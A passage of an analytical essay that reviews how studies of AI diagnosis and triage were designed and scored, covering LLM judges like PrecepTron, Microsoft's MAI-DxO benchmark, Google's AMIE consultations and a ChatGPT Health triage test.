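|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPCs | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% | 92% |
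| Landmark | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% | 67% |
| Grey Matters | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% | 95% |
| NEJM Healer | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% | 77% |
| Emergency patients | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% | 88% |

None of the three commercial models matched the doctors on all five tasks. Averaging their scores did not solve the problem, since the average agreed with doctors on 44% of Landmark answers, compared with 68% for Gemini alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another comparison in which pooling several judges helped only a little. This matters for studies that rely on a jury of models, such as the Johannesburg study.

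These percentages depend on the tolerance. A judge that ranked the Landmark answers exactly as the doctors did, but marked each one 15 points lower, would score zero on this measure. The tolerance also raises the doctors' agreement, from 54% to 88% for Kanjee and Rodman on the emergency lists.

Judges may also favour their own answers. Buckley and colleagues found no consistent sign of this in the three commercial models. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than models from other families did. The study used smaller models and short flashcard questions, which may explain the difference. Its judges could also abstain. Seven of the nine did so in about 0.5% of cases or fewer, whereas doctors abstained more often as questions got harder.

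### Training a judge on a panel's scores

PrecepTron is built on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Buckley and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. They trained one set for each rubric, on between 2 and 46 cases. Many people had answered each case, so the two Landmark training cases, for example, supplied 93 scored answers.

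Most answers in these studies received high marks, so a judge could do well by always giving high marks. To prevent this, the team repeated answers with the rarer low and middle scores during training. Without this step, agreement on the Healer cases hardly changed, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

Training improved the model's agreement with doctors on every task, by 4 to 15 points. Agreement rose from 46% to 61% on the Landmark cases, still below Gemini's 68%. Showing the untrained model five scored examples, or having software search for a better prompt, helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

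Buckley and colleagues conclude that PrecepTron matches or exceeds agreement between doctors on three of the five tasks. Their comparison slightly favors PrecepTron, because they compared doctors with each other's individual scores but compared PrecepTron with the score the doctors settled on after discussion, or with their average. These combined scores contain fewer individual errors, so a judge exactly as erratic as a doctor would tend to show higher agreement. Philipp and colleagues avoided this by comparing each doctor with the consensus of the others. Their best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, still came close to the doctors, with a kappa of 0.694 against their 0.709.

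### What it means to reproduce five studies

Buckley and colleagues then had PrecepTron regrade the answers from five published studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on. These were the two trials by Goh and colleagues, the emergency experiment, and two earlier tests of GPT-4 on the CPCs and the Healer cases. The main findings were much the same.

This reproduction is weaker support for the original studies than it sounds. PrecepTron learned to mark from the panels whose results it then reproduced, so for the emergency patients it was imitating Kanjee and Rodman on lists they had already marked. Its success shows that the doctors marked consistently enough for a model to predict their scores on new cases, which is useful evidence that they did not mark carelessly. But if a panel had given extra credit for long answers, PrecepTron would have learned to do the same and reproduced the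 results just as well. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the judge inherits its panel's preferences and does not reassess the panel's verdicts.

Some of the findings they reproduced are also looser than the original headline results. They describe o1 as "on par with" the doctors at every stage of the emergency experiment, whereas the *Science* study reported that o1 had a significant lead at the first two. The five reproductions also leave out o1-preview's 48-point lead on Grey Matters, where using the same grader for both sides would have been most useful.

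A more demanding test would be to train a second judge on a different panel, such as specialists instead of generalists, and check whether the findings hold. Buckley and colleagues suggest this but have not yet done it.

An automated judge can also agree with clinicians for different reasons. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, asked automated judges to identify incomplete answers to patients' questions. The judges did little better than chance, and when they agreed with clinicians, they seldom gave the same reason. Such a judge may misgrade unfamiliar answers even if it matches clinicians on familiar ones.

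### Cases cut short

Using PrecepTron as an automated judge, Buckley and colleagues could run an experiment that would otherwise have needed thousands of human gradings. They gave GPT-5 only the beginning of each case, starting with 10 tokens (pieces of words) and adding 10 at a time up to 190, then 100 at a time. PrecepTron graded the answer at every length. A typical CPC has about 1,600 tokens of case text, so 50 tokens, or about 40 words, is about 3% of it.

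With 50 tokens or fewer, GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis in its top ten for 42% of 50 recent CPCs, in its top three for 14%, and first for 12%. Scores reached 80% of the available marks within 50 tokens on all four Landmark cases that PrecepTron had not trained on and on four of the five Grey Matters questions. Three of those four Grey Matters scores reached 80% within 10 tokens.

There are several possible explanations, and they carry different weight for the three sets of cases.

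Lenient scoring explains much of GPT-5's success on the CPC cases. Two-thirds of the successes disappear when the list is limited to three diagnoses. The wording "50 or fewer" may also mean that GPT-5 had five attempts at each case, one at each length, with ten guesses per attempt.

The Landmark rubric is even more forgiving. An answer with the wrong final diagnosis can score 89%, because the diagnosis earns at most 2 of the 19 points. The opening of one case gave GPT-5 little information beyond a 63-year-old woman's increasing tiredness. GPT-5 suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression, but she had pernicious anaemia, a failure to absorb vitamin B12. The answer still scored at least 80%. In three of the four Landmark cases, none of GPT-5's three diagnoses was correct.

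PrecepTron also makes mistakes, which matter more here than in ordinary grading. In one CPC, a 70-year-old woman had a racing heart and fatigue, and GPT-5 listed three causes involving an abnormal heart rhythm. The correct diagnosis was a hole between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of an earlier procedure to treat an abnormal rhythm. PrecepTron gave the list 5 out of 5. Buckley and colleagues call this borderline, but it looks like a clear error. The case was one of only seven out of 50 that counted as solved under the top-three rule.

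Such errors make up a larger share of the apparent successes as real successes get rarer. Suppose GPT-5 names the right disease in 5 cases out of 100, and the judge wrongly passes 5 of the other 95. Half of the apparent successes are then mistakes. PrecepTron was trained mostly on doctors' scores for good answers to complete cases, so its training included few poor answers or incomplete cases.

Clues in the question explain most of the Grey Matters result. The researchers cut the case short but left the question whole. One case stops at "A 50 year-old woman with alcoholic cirrh", and the question then asks whether to drain fluid from her abdomen and chest. A reader can infer from the question that she probably has fluid in both places. The standard answer to the weight-loss question that the eLetter criticised barely depends on the patient.

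Memorisation is the least likely explanation. The 50 CPCs all date from 2025 or later, after GPT-5's training data ended, and neither the Landmark nor the Grey Matters cases were online at the time. *MedReaMM* (2026), a test built on published case reports, also found no notable drop in accuracy on reports from 2025. Memorisation is hardest to rule out for Grey Matters, because the podcast those cases came from is older than GPT-5 and a transcript could have reached its training data.

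Real inference from a few facts accounts for part of the CPC result. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, trained a simple word-based classifier on emergency admissions at one American centre. Given only the patient's sex and main complaint, its first choice among 50 diagnostic groups was right 37% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing, and the right group was in its top five 70% of the time. The groups were broad and covered common conditions, so these figures don't carry over directly to the rare diseases in CPCs.

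The model may also be drawing more on what the journal tends to publish than on the patient's details. One case stops at "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this", before any symptom is mentioned. GPT-5's first suggestion, anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis (an immune attack on the brain that an ovarian tumour can trigger), was correct. This would be an absurd first guess about an ordinary 19-year-old arriving at a hospital, but it is sensible for a reader who recognises the usual opening of a CPC and knows that editors like rare diseases. The case was also one of the quickest successes among 50, so luck may have played a part.

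The people who write up cases already know the diagnosis, so the opening of a case can be more informative than a real patient's first words. One CPC mentions an aneurysm at the tip of the heart within its first 30 tokens. This strongly suggests Chagas disease, which GPT-5 listed second, but in practice a doctor would learn of the aneurysm only after a scan. Zhu and colleagues found that four language models diagnosed 25% of patients correctly from records made at or before arrival and 40% from summaries written in the style of a benchmark. Deleting disease names did not shrink the gap. Some of the extra information could have come from talking to the patient on arrival, so hindsight added at most 14 points.

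Buckley and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 matches a few details to a typical patient and then produces an answer good enough for the rubric. That fits the evidence, but they didn't give the shortened cases to doctors, so we don't know whether 12% is impressive. A useful check would be to tell GPT-5 only that the patient appeared in a CPC and ask for ten diagnoses.

### The opposite verdict

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how models handle early information. The study took 21 models, including GPT-5, step by step through 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models often failed more than 80% of the questions about possible diagnoses. In a press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*,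 Rao says that models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case".

The scoring rule explains much of the disagreement. Medical students checked each answer against a list of options, and a model passed only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. In the CPC experiment, a model could list nine wrong diagnoses without penalty if the tenth was right. On the study's separate accuracy measure, the models scored only about 8 points lower on these questions than on those about diagnostic tests. The researchers had also switched off the models' optional reasoning settings, which probably lowered the scores.

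At the start of a case, a doctor needs a short list that includes the likely and the dangerous diagnoses and changes as results arrive. Neither rule fits that need. Buckley and colleagues recommend that future tests release information in stages and give credit for revising a diagnosis appropriately.

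## Published teaching cases as the answer key: Microsoft's diagnostic system

Researchers at Microsoft had already built a test that releases a case in stages, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark. They described it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that first appeared in June 2025. The benchmark is made from 304 consecutive CPCs published between 2017 and 2025. The test-taker, human or AI, first sees two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask a question, order a medical test or commit to a single diagnosis. The journal's published diagnosis is the reference standard, and the price of the medical tests ordered is a second outcome.

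### A patient played by a language model

A language model called the Gatekeeper, which is OpenAI's o4-mini, provides the information that would come from the patient and the laboratory. It has access to the whole published case, including the final diagnosis. Following rules that doctors wrote, it gives a finding only when asked for it, offers no interpretation, and refuses vague requests, such as "blood work" instead of a named blood test.

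In pilot runs, doctors and models often requested information that the published case did not include. The Gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available", but this revealed which requests differed from what the real doctors had done, and it discouraged other sensible approaches. Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper generate a made-up result that fits the rest of the case, without disclosing that it is made up.

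Another benchmark, MedR-Bench, kept the plain reply that no relevant information was available. In *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations*, Li, Li and Li (2026) examined how often the benchmark's simulator gave this reply, and whether models that got it early went on to reach the turn limit. They point out that the model, the replies and the rules of the exchange all affect when a model stops asking questions, and that overall scores do not separate these effects.

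The preprint includes a transcript that marks which replies were invented. The transcript concerns a 63-year-old woman who was short of breath and had thickened tissue around her kidneys and aorta. Microsoft's system ranked IgG4-related disease, a condition in which the immune system scars several organs, as the most likely diagnosis and ordered a blood test for the antibody IgG4. The Gatekeeper made up a normal result, 62 mg per decilitre. In response, the system moved Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of certain white blood cells, to the top of its list and ordered a biopsy to look for it.

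The model that made up the number had been given the woman's diagnosis. Real test results are sometimes misleading, but a result invented to fit the diagnosis rarely will be. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged only eight as possibly inappropriate, and decided that none gave away the diagnosis. But they were looking for hints, interpretations and results that nobody had ordered, which would not include a normal result on an ordered test, even if it steered the test-taker towards the answer.

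Invented results help both the doctors and the AI, but they probably give more help to whichever side orders more tests. Costs were $7,850 per case for OpenAI's o3 model without Microsoft's system and $2,963 for the doctors. Comparing accuracy on the cases where every decisive finding came from the published text with accuracy on the rest would show how much the invented results matter.

### What counts as correct, and what it costs

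Another language model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale that doctors wrote. A 4 or 5 counts as correct. An answer that names the core disease but misses a detail can still get a 4, as long as treatment would stay largely the same. Naming the right kind of disease with the wrong cause or site gets a 3, and so does adding an unrelated diagnosis to the right one. This scale is much stricter than the Bond score that Brodeur and colleagues used for o1-preview on CPCs, where the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list.

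The Judge is o3, which is also the model inside the best version of Microsoft's system, so it might favour its own answers. To check, doctors at the company graded 56 diagnoses from the system and 56 from human doctors. The graders disagreed with the Judge on five of the 112, and in four of the five they thought the Judge had been too strict. Kappa was 0.70 for the system's answers and 0.87 for the human doctors'. If all five disagreements had been on the system's answers and in the same direction, they would have moved its score by about 9 points, compared with a gap of 60 points between the system and the human doctors.

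The cost measure is rougher. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions until the next test order. Software matches each test to a billing code and takes the price from a large American health system's published 2023 list. The measure leaves out pain, risk and waiting time, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge.

Asking about past tests can also provide their results for free. In the transcript, the system asked whether the 63-year-old woman had had any recent scans, and the Gatekeeper replied with the findings of an abdominal CT, an abdominal MRI and a chest CT. Asking was good practice, but a doctor who ordered the same three scans would have paid for them.

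### One model in five roles

The system is called MAI-DxO, short for Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. It is a structured set of prompts that runs on top of an existing language model, which plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps the three likeliest diagnoses, with probabilities, and updates them after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate those diagnoses.
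- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite.
- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After the roles have debated, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives a diagnosis. An optional budget tracker shows what the tests would cost before the panel orders them. In the most expensive version, several panels work on the case separately and another panel picks the best answer.

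One case shows the purpose of the roles in MAI-DxO. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 on its own fixated on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisoning inside the hospital in the first round and asked the patient about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795. Asking before scanning is a good habit, but it works unusually well here because the Gatekeeper answers without the embarrassment that real patients often have reason to feel.

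| | Correct diagnosis | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI figures cover all 304 cases, while the doctors' figure covers only the newest 56. This difference doesn't unfairly favor the AI, since MAI-DxO with o3 scored 83.9% on those 56.

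The preprint's headline result was that MAI-DxO reached 80% accuracy, four times the doctors' 20%. But o3 with a short, plain prompt reached 78.6%. With no budget limit, MAI-DxO's 3.3-point gain over that was not statistically significant, though its 40% reduction in cost was. It helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models was 11 points. The later journal version seems consistent with this. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that performance depends heavily on the underlying model and that the system's gains are limited in emergency cases. So the comparison with doctors mostly reflects the performance of OpenAI's model, and Microsoft's system mostly lowers the cost.

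### Twenty-one generalists and no search engine

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors practising in the United States or Britain. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Their median experience was 12 years. They typed their questions and orders to the same Gatekeeper and were not told whether their answers were right. They had no time limit and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. Each completed about 36 cases in roughly seven hours, and the best doctor got 41% right.

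The researchers wanted to measure the doctors' own diagnostic ability, so they told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source. Medical Economics adds that the doctors had no textbooks and could not talk to colleagues. The preprint explains that the cases are on the internet, so a doctor who searched for the symptoms might find the answer. It also notes that some search engines now show AI summaries, so the baseline would have measured other AI systems as well as the doctors.

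The rule against looking things up was even-handed in one sense, since the models' basic prompt gave them no way to search either. But language models are trained on a vast amount of medical writing, which doctors consult when they need it. A closed-book test is a fair way to compare how much medicine doctors and models can recall. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system would want to know how it compares with doctors working normally.

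Doctors also normally refer patients to specialists, which the benchmark doesn't allow. A generalist who suspects an unusual cancer and sends the patient to an oncologist has done the job well, but the answer "probably a cancer, refer" would score 3 at most, which counts as wrong. Nori and colleagues use nearly the same example in their discussion. They say it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of these cases, and ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams.

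The study's data can't show how the AI compares with specialist teams, and the published cases can't provide the missing baseline. The journal prints cases that someone eventually diagnosed, so the hospitals that treated these patients would score close to 100%, however many similar patients they had failed to diagnose. To make the comparison, researchers would have to give both the AI and the teams cases that neither had solved before.

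### From four times as accurate to twice

*Science* published the peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, compared with four times as accurate in the preprint.

The AI's reported score of 83% is within the preprint's range of 79.9% to 85.5%, so the difference comes from the doctors' scores. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search. The paper also adds a set of cases from patients admitted through American emergency departments.

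| | Preprint, June 2025 | *Science*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO on CPCs | 79.9% to 85.5% | 83% |
| Generalists on CPCs, no references | 19.9% | 22% |
| Generalists on CPCs, with textbooks and search | Not tested | 36% |
| Emergency admissions, MAI-DxO against doctors | Not tested | 80% against 47% |

박 does not give the number of doctors in each group or say whether the same doctors worked with and without references. 박 also does not explain how Microsoft kept the doctors with internet access from finding the published cases. If a few did find a case, 36% overstates how much looking things up helps. If the groups consisted of different doctors, some of the 14 points may reflect a difference in skill.

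Taking the figures at face value, the preprint's ban on doctors using references lowered their score by about 14 points. Raising their score from 22% to 36% cuts the headline ratio of AI to doctor scores from 3.8 to 2.3. Because the ratio is very sensitive to the smaller number, the same 14-point gain for the AI would only have raised the ratio from 3.8 to 4.4. In percentage points, the lead fell from 61 to 47, which is still very large, and I expect most of it would remain under any reasonable change to the rules for generalists working alone.

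## Simulated consultations rated by specialists and patient actors: Google's AMIE

In Microsoft's benchmark, a language model played the patient. Google instead used actors to test AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a conversational system that questions patients, lists possible diagnoses and recommends what to do next. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors. The version tested ran on PaLM 2, which Google has since replaced with much stronger models.

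The study imitates the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which examiners mark medical students as they consult patient actors, people trained to present a particular illness. Tu and colleagues divided 159 scenarios (75 from India, 70 from Canada and 14 from the UK) among 20 actors. An actor played each scenario twice over text chat, once with a doctor and once with AMIE, in random order and for up to 20 minutes each time. Nobody told the actors which was which, and the doctors and AMIE were instructed not to reveal whether they were human.

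After each chat, the doctor or AMIE ranked three to ten possible diagnoses and proposed a plan, and the actor filled in a questionnaire. Three specialists in the relevant field, from a pool of 33, then rated both consultations. They scored the diagnoses against an answer key but relied on their own judgement for qualities such as empathy.

### Diagnoses scored against a script

The writers of each scenario chose the illness before anyone acted it out, so the reference diagnosis is correct by construction. The scripted symptoms can still fit several illnesses, so each scenario also came with a list of acceptable alternatives, and the specialists scored diagnoses against both the chosen illness and the list.

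The simulated consultations differ from ordinary practice. Only 13 of the 159 scenarios described someone without a new disease, whereas primary care doctors spend most of their time ruling disease out, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge. The actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, who may describe symptoms more clearly than most patients.

AMIE was significantly more accurate than the doctors at every list length from one to ten. It always gave ten diagnoses, while the doctors gave 5.4 on average, but it also led on top-1 accuracy (p = 0.002). The specialists counted a diagnosis as a match if it was closely related to the correct one and might have been helpful, a looser rule than the one used for the emergency patients in the *Science* study. The looser rule does not explain AMIE's lead, which remained when only exact matches counted.

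The choice of grader mattered more. Tu and colleagues had Med-PaLM 2, another Google model, grade the same lists. AMIE still scored higher, but its lead in top-1, top-2 and top-3 accuracy was no longer significant (p = 0.14, 0.07 and 0.06). Med-PaLM 2 was given only the diagnosis and the answer, while the specialists saw the whole consultation. A fluent consultation may have made them grade the diagnoses more generously. But an inconsistent automated grader would also obscure a real difference, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Specialists could have settled the matter by grading the lists without the consultations, as the doctors in the emergency experiment did.

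The UK scenarios are sample exam cases that anyone can download, so PaLM 2 may have seen them in training. They make up 14 of the 16 internal medicine scenarios, and internal medicine was one of only two specialties in which AMIE led significantly at every list length. The other was respiratory medicine, whose scenarios came from the Canadian and Indian laboratories. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the lead in internal medicine, since AMIE did worse there than in most other specialties.

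Tu and colleagues also tested whether AMIE outperformed the doctors by asking better questions. They gave it the transcripts of the doctors' consultations and asked for a diagnosis. By Med-PaLM 2's grading, AMIE did about as well with these transcripts as with those of its own consultations. The doctors had therefore collected the information they needed, but AMIE drew better conclusions from it.

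### Ratings with no answer key

The actors rated 26 qualities of each consultation and the specialists rated 32, using items from a British patient questionnaire, a British exam for physicians and a review of good communication. AMIE scored significantly higher on 25 of the actors' 26 and 30 of the specialists' 32. The exceptions were acknowledging mistakes, recommending the right level of care and not making things up.

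Some of the specialists' items concern the diagnosis and the plan, which the specialists could check against the scenario. Scores for politeness and empathy record only the rater's impression, so two raters can disagree without either being wrong.

One scenario shows how far the two standards can differ. A 45-year-old woman had chest pain for 20 minutes while walking, and the answer key gives angina or a certain kind of heart attack. The doctor's first diagnosis was acute coronary syndrome, a term that covers both, and AMIE's was unstable angina, so they were about equally accurate. The doctor told her that the problem needed escalating and that she should go to an emergency room if the pain came back. AMIE explained why it suspected angina or acid reflux, described the tests she would need and told her to get seen immediately. Much of the difference between the consultations is in style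 and length, but AMIE's advice on urgency was also better.

The specialists' apparent close agreement about AMIE's advantage may partly reflect how agreement was measured. The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* gives a kappa of 0.89 for empathy, based on whether each specialist rated AMIE at least as highly as the doctor. A specialist who saw a tie and one who thought AMIE far better therefore count as agreeing. The researchers also used Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement on a yes/no question at 50% even when nearly everyone says yes. A value of 0.89 means that two specialists gave the same answer about 19 times in 20. Cohen's kappa could be much lower on the same ratings, as it was for the test plans in the *Science* study.

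### Preference as the whole outcome

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and widely reported comparison, had no standard for whether the advice was correct. It used 195 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer the public. Health professionals compared the doctor's reply with ChatGPT's, without being told who wrote which, and preferred ChatGPT's in 79% of their ratings. They also rated the quality and empathy of each reply. ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52.

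The doctors were volunteers answering strangers in their spare time, so they are a weak stand-in for doctors at work. Newer models do well against the same kind of reply. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated more than 90% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to Reddit questions favourably in nine of ten categories. For replies tagged as coming from physicians, at least 45% of the marks were unfavourable in nine of the ten.

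Ratings of empathy also depend on who the rater thinks is speaking, whereas the correctness of a diagnosis does not depend on who makes it. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample, and the chatbot again scored higher. But participants rated replies as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of who actually had. The highest ratings went to chatbot replies that participants thought came from a physician.

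This makes blinding especially important for such ratings, but it is difficult to achieve. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's style differed noticeably from the doctors'. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, evaluators recognised ChatGPT's answers at least 98.6% of the time. Longer answers do not always get better ratings, however. The physicians in that study were rated higher, with a median answer of 77 words against ChatGPT's 186.

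### What typing cost the doctors

Doctors are used to talking to patients in person, by phone or by video. Tu and colleagues gave the doctors in their study two practice sessions with live text chat, and say this was not a formal training programme. AMIE was trained on thousands of simulated chats. Copies of the model played the patient and the doctor, and another copy criticised the doctor's performance, with instructions to look for empathy and professionalism. AMIE's training therefore used the test's format and targeted some of the qualities that the raters would judge.

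AMIE also wrote significantly more than the doctors and organised its messages better. Tu and colleagues suggest that observers may take a long reply as a sign of time and care, since patients are more satisfied when doctors spend longer with them. A doctor with 20 minutes has to type every reassuring sentence, which leaves less time for questions.

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of consultation format. In a pilot with 20 new scenarios, doctors and a newer AMIE built on Gemini each consulted by text, voice and video. An automated judge marked them on a 20-point rubric for each scenario.

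| Share of points earned | Text | Voice | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history: doctors | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Taking the history: AMIE | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Reasoning and diagnosis: doctors | 75.0% | 80.0% | 76.2% |
| Reasoning and diagnosis: AMIE | 92.5% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Whole rubric: doctors | 55.6% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| Whole rubric: AMIE | 72.4% | 73.7% | 79.7% |

Doctors scored 20 points higher for history-taking when they could speak than when they had to type, while AMIE's score did not change. AMIE's lead on the whole rubric fell from 17 points in text to 7 by voice and 11 by video. The estimates are rough because there were only 20 scenarios, and the judge was a Gemini model, like AMIE.

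The doctors' marks for diagnosis hardly changed with the format. This fits the earlier finding that AMIE could diagnose as well from the doctors' chats as from its own. When typing, the doctors seem to have questioned patients less thoroughly but still gathered most of what they needed for the diagnosis. So the chat format probably explains little of AMIE's lead in diagnostic accuracy and more of its lead in how well it conducted the consultation.

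### Doctors on video

Google's 2025–2026 studies with actors mostly kept the chat window and the scripted answers. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) added images such as skin photos and ECGs. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) followed each patient through three visits and also scored whether the plans followed clinical guidelines. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* reports that AMIE matched or beat 21 doctors in that study's 100 scenarios. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) instead compared AMIE with doctors with less than five years' experience, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

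In the main study by Nagda and colleagues, the doctors used video calls instead of a chat window. Ten primary care doctors and AMIE each consulted with professional actors in 100 scenarios. The doctors kept their cameras off because AMIE does not appear on video. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of scenarios and the doctors' in 77% (p = 0.039). The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 98% of scenarios and among the doctors' in 90%, but this difference was not significant. AMIE therefore still led in diagnosis against a fairer comparator, with the same kind of answer key.

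The actors' ratings changed much more. AMIE scored significantly higher on only two of the same 26 qualities: assessing the condition and explaining it. A smaller study finds fewer significant differences, but sample size cannot explain why the doctors tied with AMIE or scored slightly higher on seven of the 26. The doctors, the actors and AMIE had also changed, so the switch to speech may not be the only cause. According to the abstract, the actors preferred doctors for building rapport and partnership, but those gaps were 1 and 8 points and neither was significant.

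The primary care doctors who marked the recordings still preferred AMIE, giving it 82% for empathy and the doctors it was compared with 71%, a significant difference. The actors' scores of 76% and 69% were not significantly different. The study had no answer key, so it cannot show which group's ratings are better. The actors' ratings are closer to what a patient would feel, though the actors had no illness to worry about. The primary care doctors had more medical knowledge, but Nagda and colleagues appear to have used only one for each scenario, where Tu and colleagues had used three.

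The evaluators also gave AMIE 83% on the scenario rubrics and the doctors 68%. The gap was largest for observing and examining the patient, where AMIE scored 74% and the doctors 47%. AMIE often guided patients through a physical examination on camera, while the doctors relied more on questions. The rubric for a woman with stomach inflammation includes points for checking for pallor and for noting that she is not in severe distress. A doctor who looked, saw nothing wrong and did not mention it could miss those points. The extra examination did little for the diagnosis, since a text-only AMIE got 90% right without seeing the patients. Nagda and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether such examinations are worth the time.

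### Real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE on real patients at the Boston hospital that supplied the emergency cases for the *Science* study. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one.

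Because real patients have no script that specifies the diagnosis, the researchers used the final diagnosis in each patient's medical record eight weeks after the visit. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included it in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. The top-3 figure in the video study was 98%, but the two versions of AMIE ran on different models. Real patients are probably harder to diagnose than scripted actors, and a medical record is a less certain standard than a script.

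The record was not independent of AMIE either. Before each appointment, the clinic gave the doctor AMIE's transcript and summary, including its possible diagnoses, which AMIE had also shared with the patient. If doctors accepted AMIE's suggestions and wrote them in the record, incorporation bias would have raised AMIE's score. Later tests or visits could have corrected some of these diagnoses, but many minor complaints clear up before anyone confirms the cause.

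Blinded evaluators also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the doctors'. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. They judged the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective, qualities that the scripted studies did not rate separately. The doctors had seen the patient and could read AMIE's notes, so the evaluators were comparing AMIE alone with doctors who had AMIE's help.

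Patients reported high satisfaction, and their attitudes to AI improved after the chat. But the study had no comparison group of patients who chatted with a doctor, so it cannot show whether AMIE's advantage in communication extends to real patients. The participants had also volunteered to talk to an AI, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints and anyone without a computer or similar device.

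Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced a larger test with the American healthcare provider Included Health. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes that study as ongoing. The Boston study had no comparison group whose doctors never saw AMIE's suggestions, but random assignment makes one possible.

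## Triage levels set by guidelines and three doctors: the ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 to answer health questions and suggest how soon to see a doctor. The public uses it without the supervision that doctors gave AMIE's chats with patients in Boston. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, began testing the service two days after its launch. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the reference standard called for.

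The reference standard in this study is a level of urgency rather than a diagnosis. Level A means monitoring at home, B means seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C means seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D means going to the emergency department now. The study has no comparator because nobody gave the same messages to a doctor or triage nurse. The results therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT Health does better or worse than a clinician would.

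The researchers wrote 60 vignettes, two for each of 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. Each vignette had 16 variants, which changed the patient's sex and race, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of transport. Five team members entered the resulting 960 messages, starting a new conversation for each. According to the study log, the underlying model was a small version of GPT-5, which is far behind today's models.

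Every message ended with instructions for ChatGPT Health to choose one triage level by letter, explain its advice in at most 150 words and state its confidence. It also had to rely only on the message and choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. On the 30 vignettes with a single correct level, it chose that level in 35% of answers when the level was A, 93% for B, 77% for C and 48% for D.

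### How three doctors set the levels

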